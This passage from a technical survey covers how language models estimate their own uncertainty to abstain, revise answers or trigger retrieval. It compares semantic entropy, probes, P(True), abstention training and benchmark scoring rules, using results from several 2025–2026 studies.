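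### Asking the model and reading its activations

Another score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true. A new prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, and the score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Hedging in ordinary answers is a much less useful signal. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when nobody asks models for their confidence, they hedge in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. As a confidence score, hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56, little better than chance.

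A probe is a second model that predicts a language model's errors, like those used with image classifiers. It is usually a logistic regression on the language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe adds almost no computation per question, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate ten more answers. If the probe uses the activations from just before the answer begins, the system can reject a question without generating an answer.

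Farquhar and colleagues compared these scores on 30 combinations of task and model, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed from the likelihoods of whole texts, and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for the much larger models in use today.

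Semantic entropy is designed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. It misses errors the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception learned from its training data.

### Confident wrong answers

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, looked for these repeated errors in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options), and kept 150 from each set for testing.

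Qwen3 4B's answers to many trivia questions had almost zero semantic entropy, but some were wrong. Semantic entropy cannot separate these confident errors from confident correct answers, because they all have the same score. The probe gave them different scores, and the wrong answers often had higher risk scores. Comparing answers from several models can also expose some confident errors. The table shows the AUROC on TriviaQA for semantic entropy, the probe, and a logistic regression that combines them.

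| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The rank correlation between semantic entropy and the probe was between 0.34 and 0.54, so each had some information that the other lacked. Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining them generally improves selective prediction. Their detailed results support this for Qwen and Gemma but mostly not for the other two models. Across the three question sets, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only 5 of 12 cases, all with Qwen or Gemma. Many of the differences are also small enough to be noise in a 150-question test.

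The results look slightly better by E-AURC, which improved in 7 of the 12 cases. With Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe worsened the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the E-AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. E-AURC gives the most weight to confident errors, which the probe is meant to find.

The combination often did worse than semantic entropy alone, probably in part because Phillips and colleagues fitted the probe and the combining regression to the same questions. A probe looks more accurate on questions it was trained on than on new ones, so the regression probably gave it too much weight. They acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

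Adding the probe to sequence likelihood helped more, raising the average AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.65 to 0.81. But the probe alone reached 0.80, so a developer who has a probe gains little by adding sequence likelihood.

Phillips and colleagues also tested whether a threshold set in advance would keep the error rate at a chosen target. For each target between 5% and 30%, they picked the loosest threshold that met it on 150 calibration questions, then measured the error rate on the test questions. With semantic entropy, the error rate differed from the target by an average of 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. Adding the probe reduced the average difference to 5 points on TriviaQA but raised it to 16 on BioASQ and 49 on MedicalQA.

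The MedicalQA figures partly reflect how the study scores thresholds that keep no answers. In those cases, the study used the model's error rate on all questions, which was about 80%. A system that rejected every answer therefore appears to have missed its target badly, even though it gave no wrong answers. Such a system would still be useless, and the models were probably too weak for these questions whichever score was used.

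The thresholds also had no safety margin. If a threshold keeps 20 calibration answers and one is wrong, it meets a 5% target exactly, but the 95% binomial upper bound on its true error rate is about 22%. The misses therefore show that the whole procedure was unreliable, and better scores alone would not fix it.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train the model itself to abstain instead of adding a gate. One method, R-Tuning, records which training questions the model gets right. It then trains the model to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" for the questions it got right and "I am unsure" for the others. At test time, an answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

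Newer methods use reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By Chow's rule, the model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% sure of being right. If abstaining instead earns a reward $r$, this threshold becomes $(1+r)/2$, so setting $r$ to −0.5 should lower it to 25%, and setting $r$ to 0.5 should raise it to 75%.

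In practice, changing the reward for abstaining barely changes how often the model answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5 7B with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, these versions answered 52%, 51% and 47% of the questions, respectively. Across three models and three question sets, the share of questions answered varied with the reward by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations.

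They also tried more extreme rewards for abstaining. At −1, abstaining is penalised as much as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the model should abstain only if its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right, but its coverage dropped abruptly and then changed little as the reward rose further. The paper cites 2026 work by Che and colleagues, who attribute this drop to the training signal fading during optimisation. A developer therefore can't reliably get a particular coverage by choosing the reward.

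### Comparing at the same coverage

A model trained to abstain has one fixed coverage, which makes it hard to compare with a gate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't show which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

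They therefore set the gate's threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then compare the error rates of the answers. At this matched coverage, a system can have fewer errors either because it produces more right answers or because it rejects more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. If $r_0$ is the starting model's error rate on all questions and $c$ is the coverage, the selective risk is

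$$r(c)=\frac{r_0}{c}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of rejected questions that the starting model got wrong, also called rejection precision.

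Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which it originally got wrong. On the other 70, it corrects four more errors than it introduces, which leaves 40 − 24 − 4 = 12 wrong answers, an error rate of 17%. A gate that rejected 30 of the starting model's answers with the same precision would leave 16 wrong answers, or 23%, because it would not correct any of the answers it kept.

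Zhang and colleagues first compared TruthRL with gates on the untrained starting models. They used Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects. The table gives the averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Rejection precision | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gate using average token log-probability | 59.47% | 0 |
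| Gate using P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Gate using semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

Semantic entropy was as good as the trained model for deciding which questions to reject. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it gave more right answers. Feng and colleagues had similarly found that training an image classifier to reject inputs helped mostly by making it a better classifier. (The table leaves out tiny differences between repeated runs of the starting models.)

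Rejection precision looks high partly because the questions are hard. The published figures imply that the starting models got about 55% of the questions wrong on average, so random rejection would have a precision of about 55%. Rejecting by token log-probability was only slightly better, perhaps because the models reasoned before answering, which left the final words almost settled. The measure also counts a rejection as correct if the starting model got the question wrong. The trained model gives no answer when it abstains, so nobody can tell whether it would now have got the question right.

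If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy followed by a gate should work at least as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the same starting models on the same questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then adding a gate. The table shows average error rates in percent. Within each row, every system answers the same share of questions. UCPO is another reinforcement learning method, designed to avoid the collapse in coverage. The TruthRL row averages the results for its three abstention rewards.

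| Abstention training method | Its own error rate | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 27.4 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

Accuracy training with a probe had the lowest average error rate in every row. Its average was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 1.5 lower than TruthRL's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's. A gate on the untrained starting model also had a lower error rate than R-Tuning and UCPO, so TruthRL is the only serious competitor. The new method did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its average gain came from Qwen3 8B, where its error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, its error rate was slightly higher on average. The 1.5-point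 difference is therefore weak evidence that the method is more accurate than TruthRL. However, the method also lets users change its threshold at any time.

Training for accuracy sometimes damaged the model's confidence signals. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of the scores that don't use labels often fell substantially. The probe held up better because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one after training. Developers who train a model further should therefore refit its probe and reset the threshold.

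A gate can also filter the answers of a model that has learned to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 8B. At low coverage, TruthRL with a probe matched and sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model, so learning to abstain may still help. But a gate can only lower coverage further, because the model gives no answer to keep when it abstains.

In these experiments, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions from memory. Zhang and colleagues leave larger models, systems that look up documents, and agents that carry out tasks to later work. Phillips and colleagues likewise tested only small models and short answers. Neither study shows how well a frontier model can hold back a flawed program or a wrong step in a long argument.

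### Do tests reward guessing?

Most tests of language models count the share of questions answered correctly and give no credit for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a major reason why models keep hallucinating (stating plausible falsehoods). They compare the models to students in an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none, so even an unlikely guess raises the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements. Developers use scores on such tests to choose and tune models, which favours models that guess.

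*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
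| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With ordinary prompts, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. The order reverses once the instructions say that guessing is free. The table also shows how well GPT-5-mini chose what to hold back. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. About nine in ten of the answers it had held back would therefore have been wrong, compared with 57% of those it gave in response to ordinary prompts. (This assumes that the new instruction didn't change many of its other answers.)

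Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so by Chow's rule a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because they expect separate hallucination tests to have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

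They tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple gate in which each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the gate lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, although it also prevented many errors. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the gate improved every model's score at every penalty. When errors carried no penalty, the models used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining. Without the gate, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than answering nothing. They were too confident even when the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

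*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about tests but adds another cause. After their initial training, many models learn from human ratings, and people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In that case, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to bluff.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test with explicit penalties is less like ordinary use. A good assistant should judge from the context how serious an error would be, and a test that states the rule in the prompt doesn't measure this.

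It is also unclear how much test scoring affects what developers do. Guessing clearly raises accuracy, but GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions even though most benchmarks penalize abstaining. TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when the reward for abstaining changed a lot. Better scoring rules would make comparisons fair to cautious models, but may not be enough to produce models that abstain at the right times.

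### Frontier models on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that does penalise wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. The total is scaled to between −100 and 100. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

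Scores are now much higher. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing these scores directly with those from 2025 would understate the progress. The models did about equally well on the public and private questions, so there is little sign that they had memorised the public ones.

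The model with the most right answers was Claude Fable 5.1, at 68%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among all those it did not get right. It differs from selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. Suppose two models both have a hallucination rate of 50%. If one gets 90% of questions right, it gets 5% wrong, and its selective risk is about 5%. If the other gets 20% right, it gets 40% wrong, and its selective risk is 67%.

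The published figures are enough to estimate the selective risk of two leading models, since the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The estimates below leave out partly right answers and are approximate because the figures are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
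| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gives far fewer wrong ones. This doesn't prove that Gemini is better at detecting its own errors, because the two models answer different shares of the questions. Claude might do as well or better if only its highest-confidence answers were kept, but testing this would require a confidence score for every answer.

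The ranking also depends on the penalty. With one point off for each error, the two models are only 8 points apart. With nine points off, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −130, far below the score of a model that refused every question. Claude might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty, but the four older frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained far too rarely.

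## When does revising uncertain answers make them better?

Revising uncertain answers raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. In most of the studies below, the improvement comes from the second attempt itself, and limiting revision to uncertain answers mainly saves computation. Sometimes revising every answer lowers accuracy, but revising only the uncertain ones raises it.

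Finding errors and fixing them are separate abilities. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its own errors and a Claude model detected only 10%, yet both corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a more accurate DeepSeek model. The paper attributes DeepSeek's lower correction rate to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct.

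### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

The recovery rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right. The harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. In a group of answers with error rate $e$, revising everything changes the accuracy by

$$\Delta = e\,r - (1-e)\,h.$$

This is positive exactly when

$$e > \frac{h}{h+r},$$

so the right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Revising a group with fewer errors than this lowers its accuracy.

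In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many answers open models fixed and broke when they reconsidered them without new information. Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ, each about a short passage, and got 349 wrong. Its second attempt fixed 122 of these (a recovery rate of 35.0%) and broke 159 of the 2,921 right answers (a harm rate of 5.4%). Although the model was about six times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, at these rates revising every answer raises accuracy only if more than 13.5% of the first answers are wrong (the break-even error rate). Here 10.7% were wrong, so revising them all left 37 fewer right answers and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

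The table shows the same calculation for Zhang's other detailed counts. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

| Model and task | Error rate | Recovery | Harm | Break-even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | +1.7 |
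| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.4% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8.0% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 33.4% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 7.7% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 35.8% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate, but the smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. It still gained 25.5 points because it started with few right answers.

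A gate can help by selecting answers with a higher error rate for revision. Suppose it flags 654 of the larger Llama's answers, a fifth of the total, and 200 of the 349 errors are among them, so 31% of the flagged answers are wrong. If revision fixes wrong answers and breaks correct ones at the same rates in every group, it fixes about 70 of the flagged answers and breaks about 25, which raises overall accuracy by 1.4 points. Revising the other 2,616 answers would fix about 52 and break about 134. Even a gate that flagged exactly the 349 wrong answers would raise accuracy by only 3.7 points, because the second attempt gets 227 of them wrong again.

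Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, state the same condition in terms of the answers the gate flags. The share of wrong answers it flags, divided by the share of right answers it flags, must exceed $(1-e)h/(er)$. For the larger Llama on BoolQ, this threshold is 159/122, or 1.3, and the gate in the example has a ratio of 3.7. A very strict gate can often meet the condition by revising a handful of answers, but it then gains almost nothing, so Chen, Qu and Wang also require a gain of at least one percentage point.

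If a system keeps revising and the two rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards $r/(r+h)$ from any starting point. At that accuracy, each round fixes as many answers as it breaks. For the larger Llama, this limit is 86.5%. If revision never breaks a correct answer, accuracy after $t$ rounds is $1-(1-r)^t(1-a_0)$, where $a_0$ is the initial accuracy, and approaches 100%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this formula. In practice, the recovery rate probably falls from round to round because the easier errors are fixed first.

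Experimenters can artificially prevent revision from doing harm by using the correct answers to decide which outputs to revise. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) note that critics traced some early reports of successful self-correction to this use of the correct answers. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested models without this help and found that they often failed to improve their reasoning. Their title, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, shaped much of the later debate.

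### When the rates differ between groups

The example of the 654 flagged answers assumed the same rates in every group, but a model may be more likely to change a right answer when it is uncertain than when it is confident. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes "fragile correct steps", which are correct reasoning steps that may come out wrong when the model rewrites them. If the harm rate among the flagged answers were 20% instead of 5.4%, revision would make 91 right answers wrong and correct 70 wrong ones. The break-even error rate would rise to 36%, above the group's 31%. The rule still holds only if it uses the flagged group's own rates, which a developer has to measure on labelled examples.

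*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 ten-option exam questions from MMLU-Pro and flagged an answer if the model's probabilities for the options had high entropy or a low maximum. For each flagged question, the model was shown its earlier answer and told to discard it and work the problem out again.

The gate flagged 7,347 answers, of which 4,216 were wrong. The second attempt fixed 69% of the wrong answers and broke 3.4% of the right ones. At those rates, re-asking helps whenever more than 4.7% of the answers are wrong. Among the 4,685 unflagged answers, 10.9% were wrong, so re-asking these as well should have added about 210 right answers at the same rates. But when Sun re-asked every question, the total rose by only about 38. The model probably repeated its confident errors more often than its uncertain ones.

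### What the gate adds

Overall accuracy in Sun's experiment rose from 60.72% to 84.03% when 61% of the questions were re-asked, and to 84.35% when all of them were. The gain came from the second attempt, and the gate avoided 39% of the extra calls with accuracy 0.3 points lower than re-asking everything. Re-asking the same number of questions chosen at random would have gained about 14 points instead of 23, so the score was good at finding the answers worth revising.

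The size of the improvement needs more caution, because the model's first attempt scored far below what DeepSeek's models normally get on this test. It got only 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions right, where guessing would get 10%. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) lists 81.2% for an earlier version without its extended reasoning mode, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 85.0% for Sun's model with that mode on. The second attempt therefore brought the model roughly to its usual level.

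Sun attributes this pattern to the model committing to an answer too early when it is unsure. A problem with how the experiment elicited or read the first answers could also produce it. The new instruction alone is not the cause, since using it on the first attempt lowered accuracy. The reported thresholds are also inconsistent, because the paper's sweep implies that the pair named for the main result should flag about 76% of the questions, not 61%.

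Gains were much smaller when the first answers were already good. Qwen3 235B improved from 81.4% to 82.6% on the same questions, with 65% of them re-asked. On MMLU, an easier test with four options per question, DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 91.13% to 91.18%, a net gain of seven correct answers out of 14,042.

Zhang's study covers more models, with results for 82 combinations of 29 open models and the three tasks. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also trained gates to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help or hurt, using features such as token probabilities, answer format and length. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the combinations.

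| Model and task | Keep everything | Revise everything | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. It let through 276 revisions that fixed wrong answers and 106 that broke correct ones. With Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated the entire 27.6-point gain from revising everything. Comparing a gate only with the original answers would hide this kind of failure. It would also make the gate look responsible for almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement on GSM8K, where selection added only 0.6 points.

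The gate beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. It won by at least one percentage point in only nine of these 78 cases, seven of them on BoolQ. Revising everything did the most damage on BoolQ, so a gate had more to prevent there.

Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory. For some results, the surviving records do not show that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they are, so the failures are more convincing than the successes. Zhang could check the accuracies before and after revision against individual answers for only two of the 82 combinations. Three gates supposedly revised every answer, yet their accuracy differs from that of revising everything.

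The wording of the revision request also matters. Zhang tested five versions on BoolQ with 11 models, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Pressing the models to change their answers added more errors than corrections. Recovery and harm therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model and task, so a developer who rewrites the prompt has to measure them again.

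### Fixing the answer or fixing its format

A second attempt can raise measured accuracy without any better reasoning. Test software marks a response wrong if it can't find a final answer in the text. Suppose ten of a hundred responses stop at the length limit before stating an answer, and the model had already worked out seven of those correctly. A second attempt that states all ten answers raises accuracy by seven points.

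*The Calibration Floor* separates the effects of content and format by dividing the change in accuracy into a part from questions with a readable answer both times and a part from questions where readability changed. In 12 of the 29 combinations of model and task, a substantial share of first answers were unreadable, and the format effects were generally larger than the content effects. Revision seemed to hurt with one set of prompts and help with another because the unreadable answers moved from the second attempt to the first.

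To test the explanation, Chen, Qu and Wang took reasoning that the models had written and forced them to state an answer from it in a fixed format. This removed a median of 71% of the difference between the apparent gain and the gain in content. In five tests with two much larger models, revision raised measured accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the net gain was exactly zero on questions where the answers before and after revision were both readable.

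In these experiments, a gate was worth using in at most one combination, and its gain on new questions was negligible. Models with 0.8 or 2 billion parameters changed many answers, but their confidence scores predicted too poorly which changes would help. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had better confidence scores but rarely changed an answer. These results do not rule out gains elsewhere, but they give reason to doubt very low first scores, including Llama-3.1-8B's 17% on school mathematics. Counting the unreadable answers before and after revision is a quick check.

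### Answers that a model can check

Revision is more likely to help when the model can check its answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues asked five models to find true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, a task known as SAT. Finding such values can be hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. They also used difficult reasoning puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) and expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with rates calculated from the published shares of fixed and broken answers.

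| Task | Error rate | Recovery | Harm | Break-even | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 75.6%, 93.6% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | 35.0%, 34.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 89% | 12% | 77% | 86% | 11.0%, 13.5% |

On SAT, revision turned no right answers into wrong ones, so a gate could save computation but could not improve accuracy. The other four models also gained on SAT, and none of them changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On HLE, Claude changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained five questions out of 200, because it had so few right answers to lose. That gain was not statistically significant, and a model that is mostly guessing may just replace one guess with another.

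Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate 23 types of BBEH puzzle by how easy the answers are to check. Puzzles with easier-to-check answers tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Revision raised scores by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4 points on film recommendations. The correlation between the gain from revision and how much reasoning a puzzle needs was 0.54. The ratings are subjective, although the two models largely agreed, and other differences between the puzzles may explain part of the pattern.

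A model's judgment of its own answer is often too unreliable to decide when to revise. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models revised whenever they judged their answer wrong in a single self-check. Averaged over repeated rounds, these revisions broke more answers than they fixed. A trained confidence score did slightly better in Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Llama-2-7B revised only the reasoning steps with confidence below 0.5, and its average accuracy on five tasks rose from 53.3% to 53.7%.

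A system can also combine revision with rejection, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning*, trained models to reconsider an answer using its uncertainty score and either correct it or decline to answer. Llama's accuracy on the science questions it answered was 77.2%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training on the same questions. But it declined 11.9% of the questions and answered only 68.0% of all questions correctly, so most of the improvement came from withholding wrong answers. With Vicuna, a related model, the share of all questions answered correctly rose by 3.8 points, so correction contributed more.

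### Looking up evidence

A model that lacks a fact is unlikely to produce it by reasoning again. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, which gives the second attempt new information. But irrelevant or misleading passages can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, give a simple rule for when to search. Let $P_{\text{param}}$ be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, $P_{\text{ret}}$ the chance that the search finds the right passages, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ the chance that the model then answers correctly from them. A search pays if

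$$P_{\text{ret}}\,P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}.$$

If the search succeeds 70% of the time and the model uses good passages correctly 80% of the time, the left side is 56%, so the system should search only when its answer from memory has more than a 44% chance of being wrong. This is a special case of the break-even rule, in which the second answer is equally likely to be right whether or not the first one was. The calculation also assumes that a model with the wrong passages always answers incorrectly. A model that can ignore bad passages turns fewer right answers into wrong ones, so searching improves accuracy at lower error rates as well.

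The best test of a gate is to compare it with never searching and always searching. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B on six sets of 500 questions. Questions in the last three sets in the table require combining several facts. The gate columns use the uncertainty score that worked best on each set.

| Question set | Never search | Always search | Gate | Searches per question with the gate |
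|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 0.99 |

On SQuAD and HotpotQA, always searching added more than 12 points, and the gate added less than one more because it sent nearly every question to search. The gate was most useful on TriviaQA, where the model could answer many questions without searching and always searching lowered the overall result. There, the gate beat always searching by 5.2 points with about a quarter of the searches. These figures slightly overstate the gates' benefit because they use the best uncertainty score for each dataset, which is known only after testing. On TriviaQA, results with the five main uncertainty scores ranged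 from 64.0% to 65.0%, all better than always searching or never searching.

*Decide Then Retrieve* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-72B. Average exact-match accuracy on five question sets was 31.9% without searching, 38.8% with a standard search for every question, and 40.5% with the new method, which searched for 75% of questions. The gain over standard search doesn't come only from choosing when to search, because the method also searches differently, using both the question and a passage written by the model as queries. Changing only the threshold for searching had mixed effects. Searching for 54% of TriviaQA questions instead of 71% raised accuracy from 66.2% to 67.2%, but searching for 73% of HotpotQA questions instead of 84% lowered it from 40.7% to 39.9%.

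A gate may reduce the number of searches even where it does not improve accuracy. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), a gate based on disagreement between sampled answers was about as accurate as always searching, with about half the searches. The experiment used an old model, OpenAI's davinci-002.

A score that is good at finding errors may not be good at deciding when to search, and vice versa. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that DRAGIN, which searches when the model is uncertain about words it is generating, was among the most accurate systems even though its score was poor at predicting which questions the model could answer without searching. DRAGIN averaged two to three searches per question, so the extra evidence may have mattered more than the timing. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the entropy of the next word can also be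 high when a search would not help, such as when several wordings are equally good.

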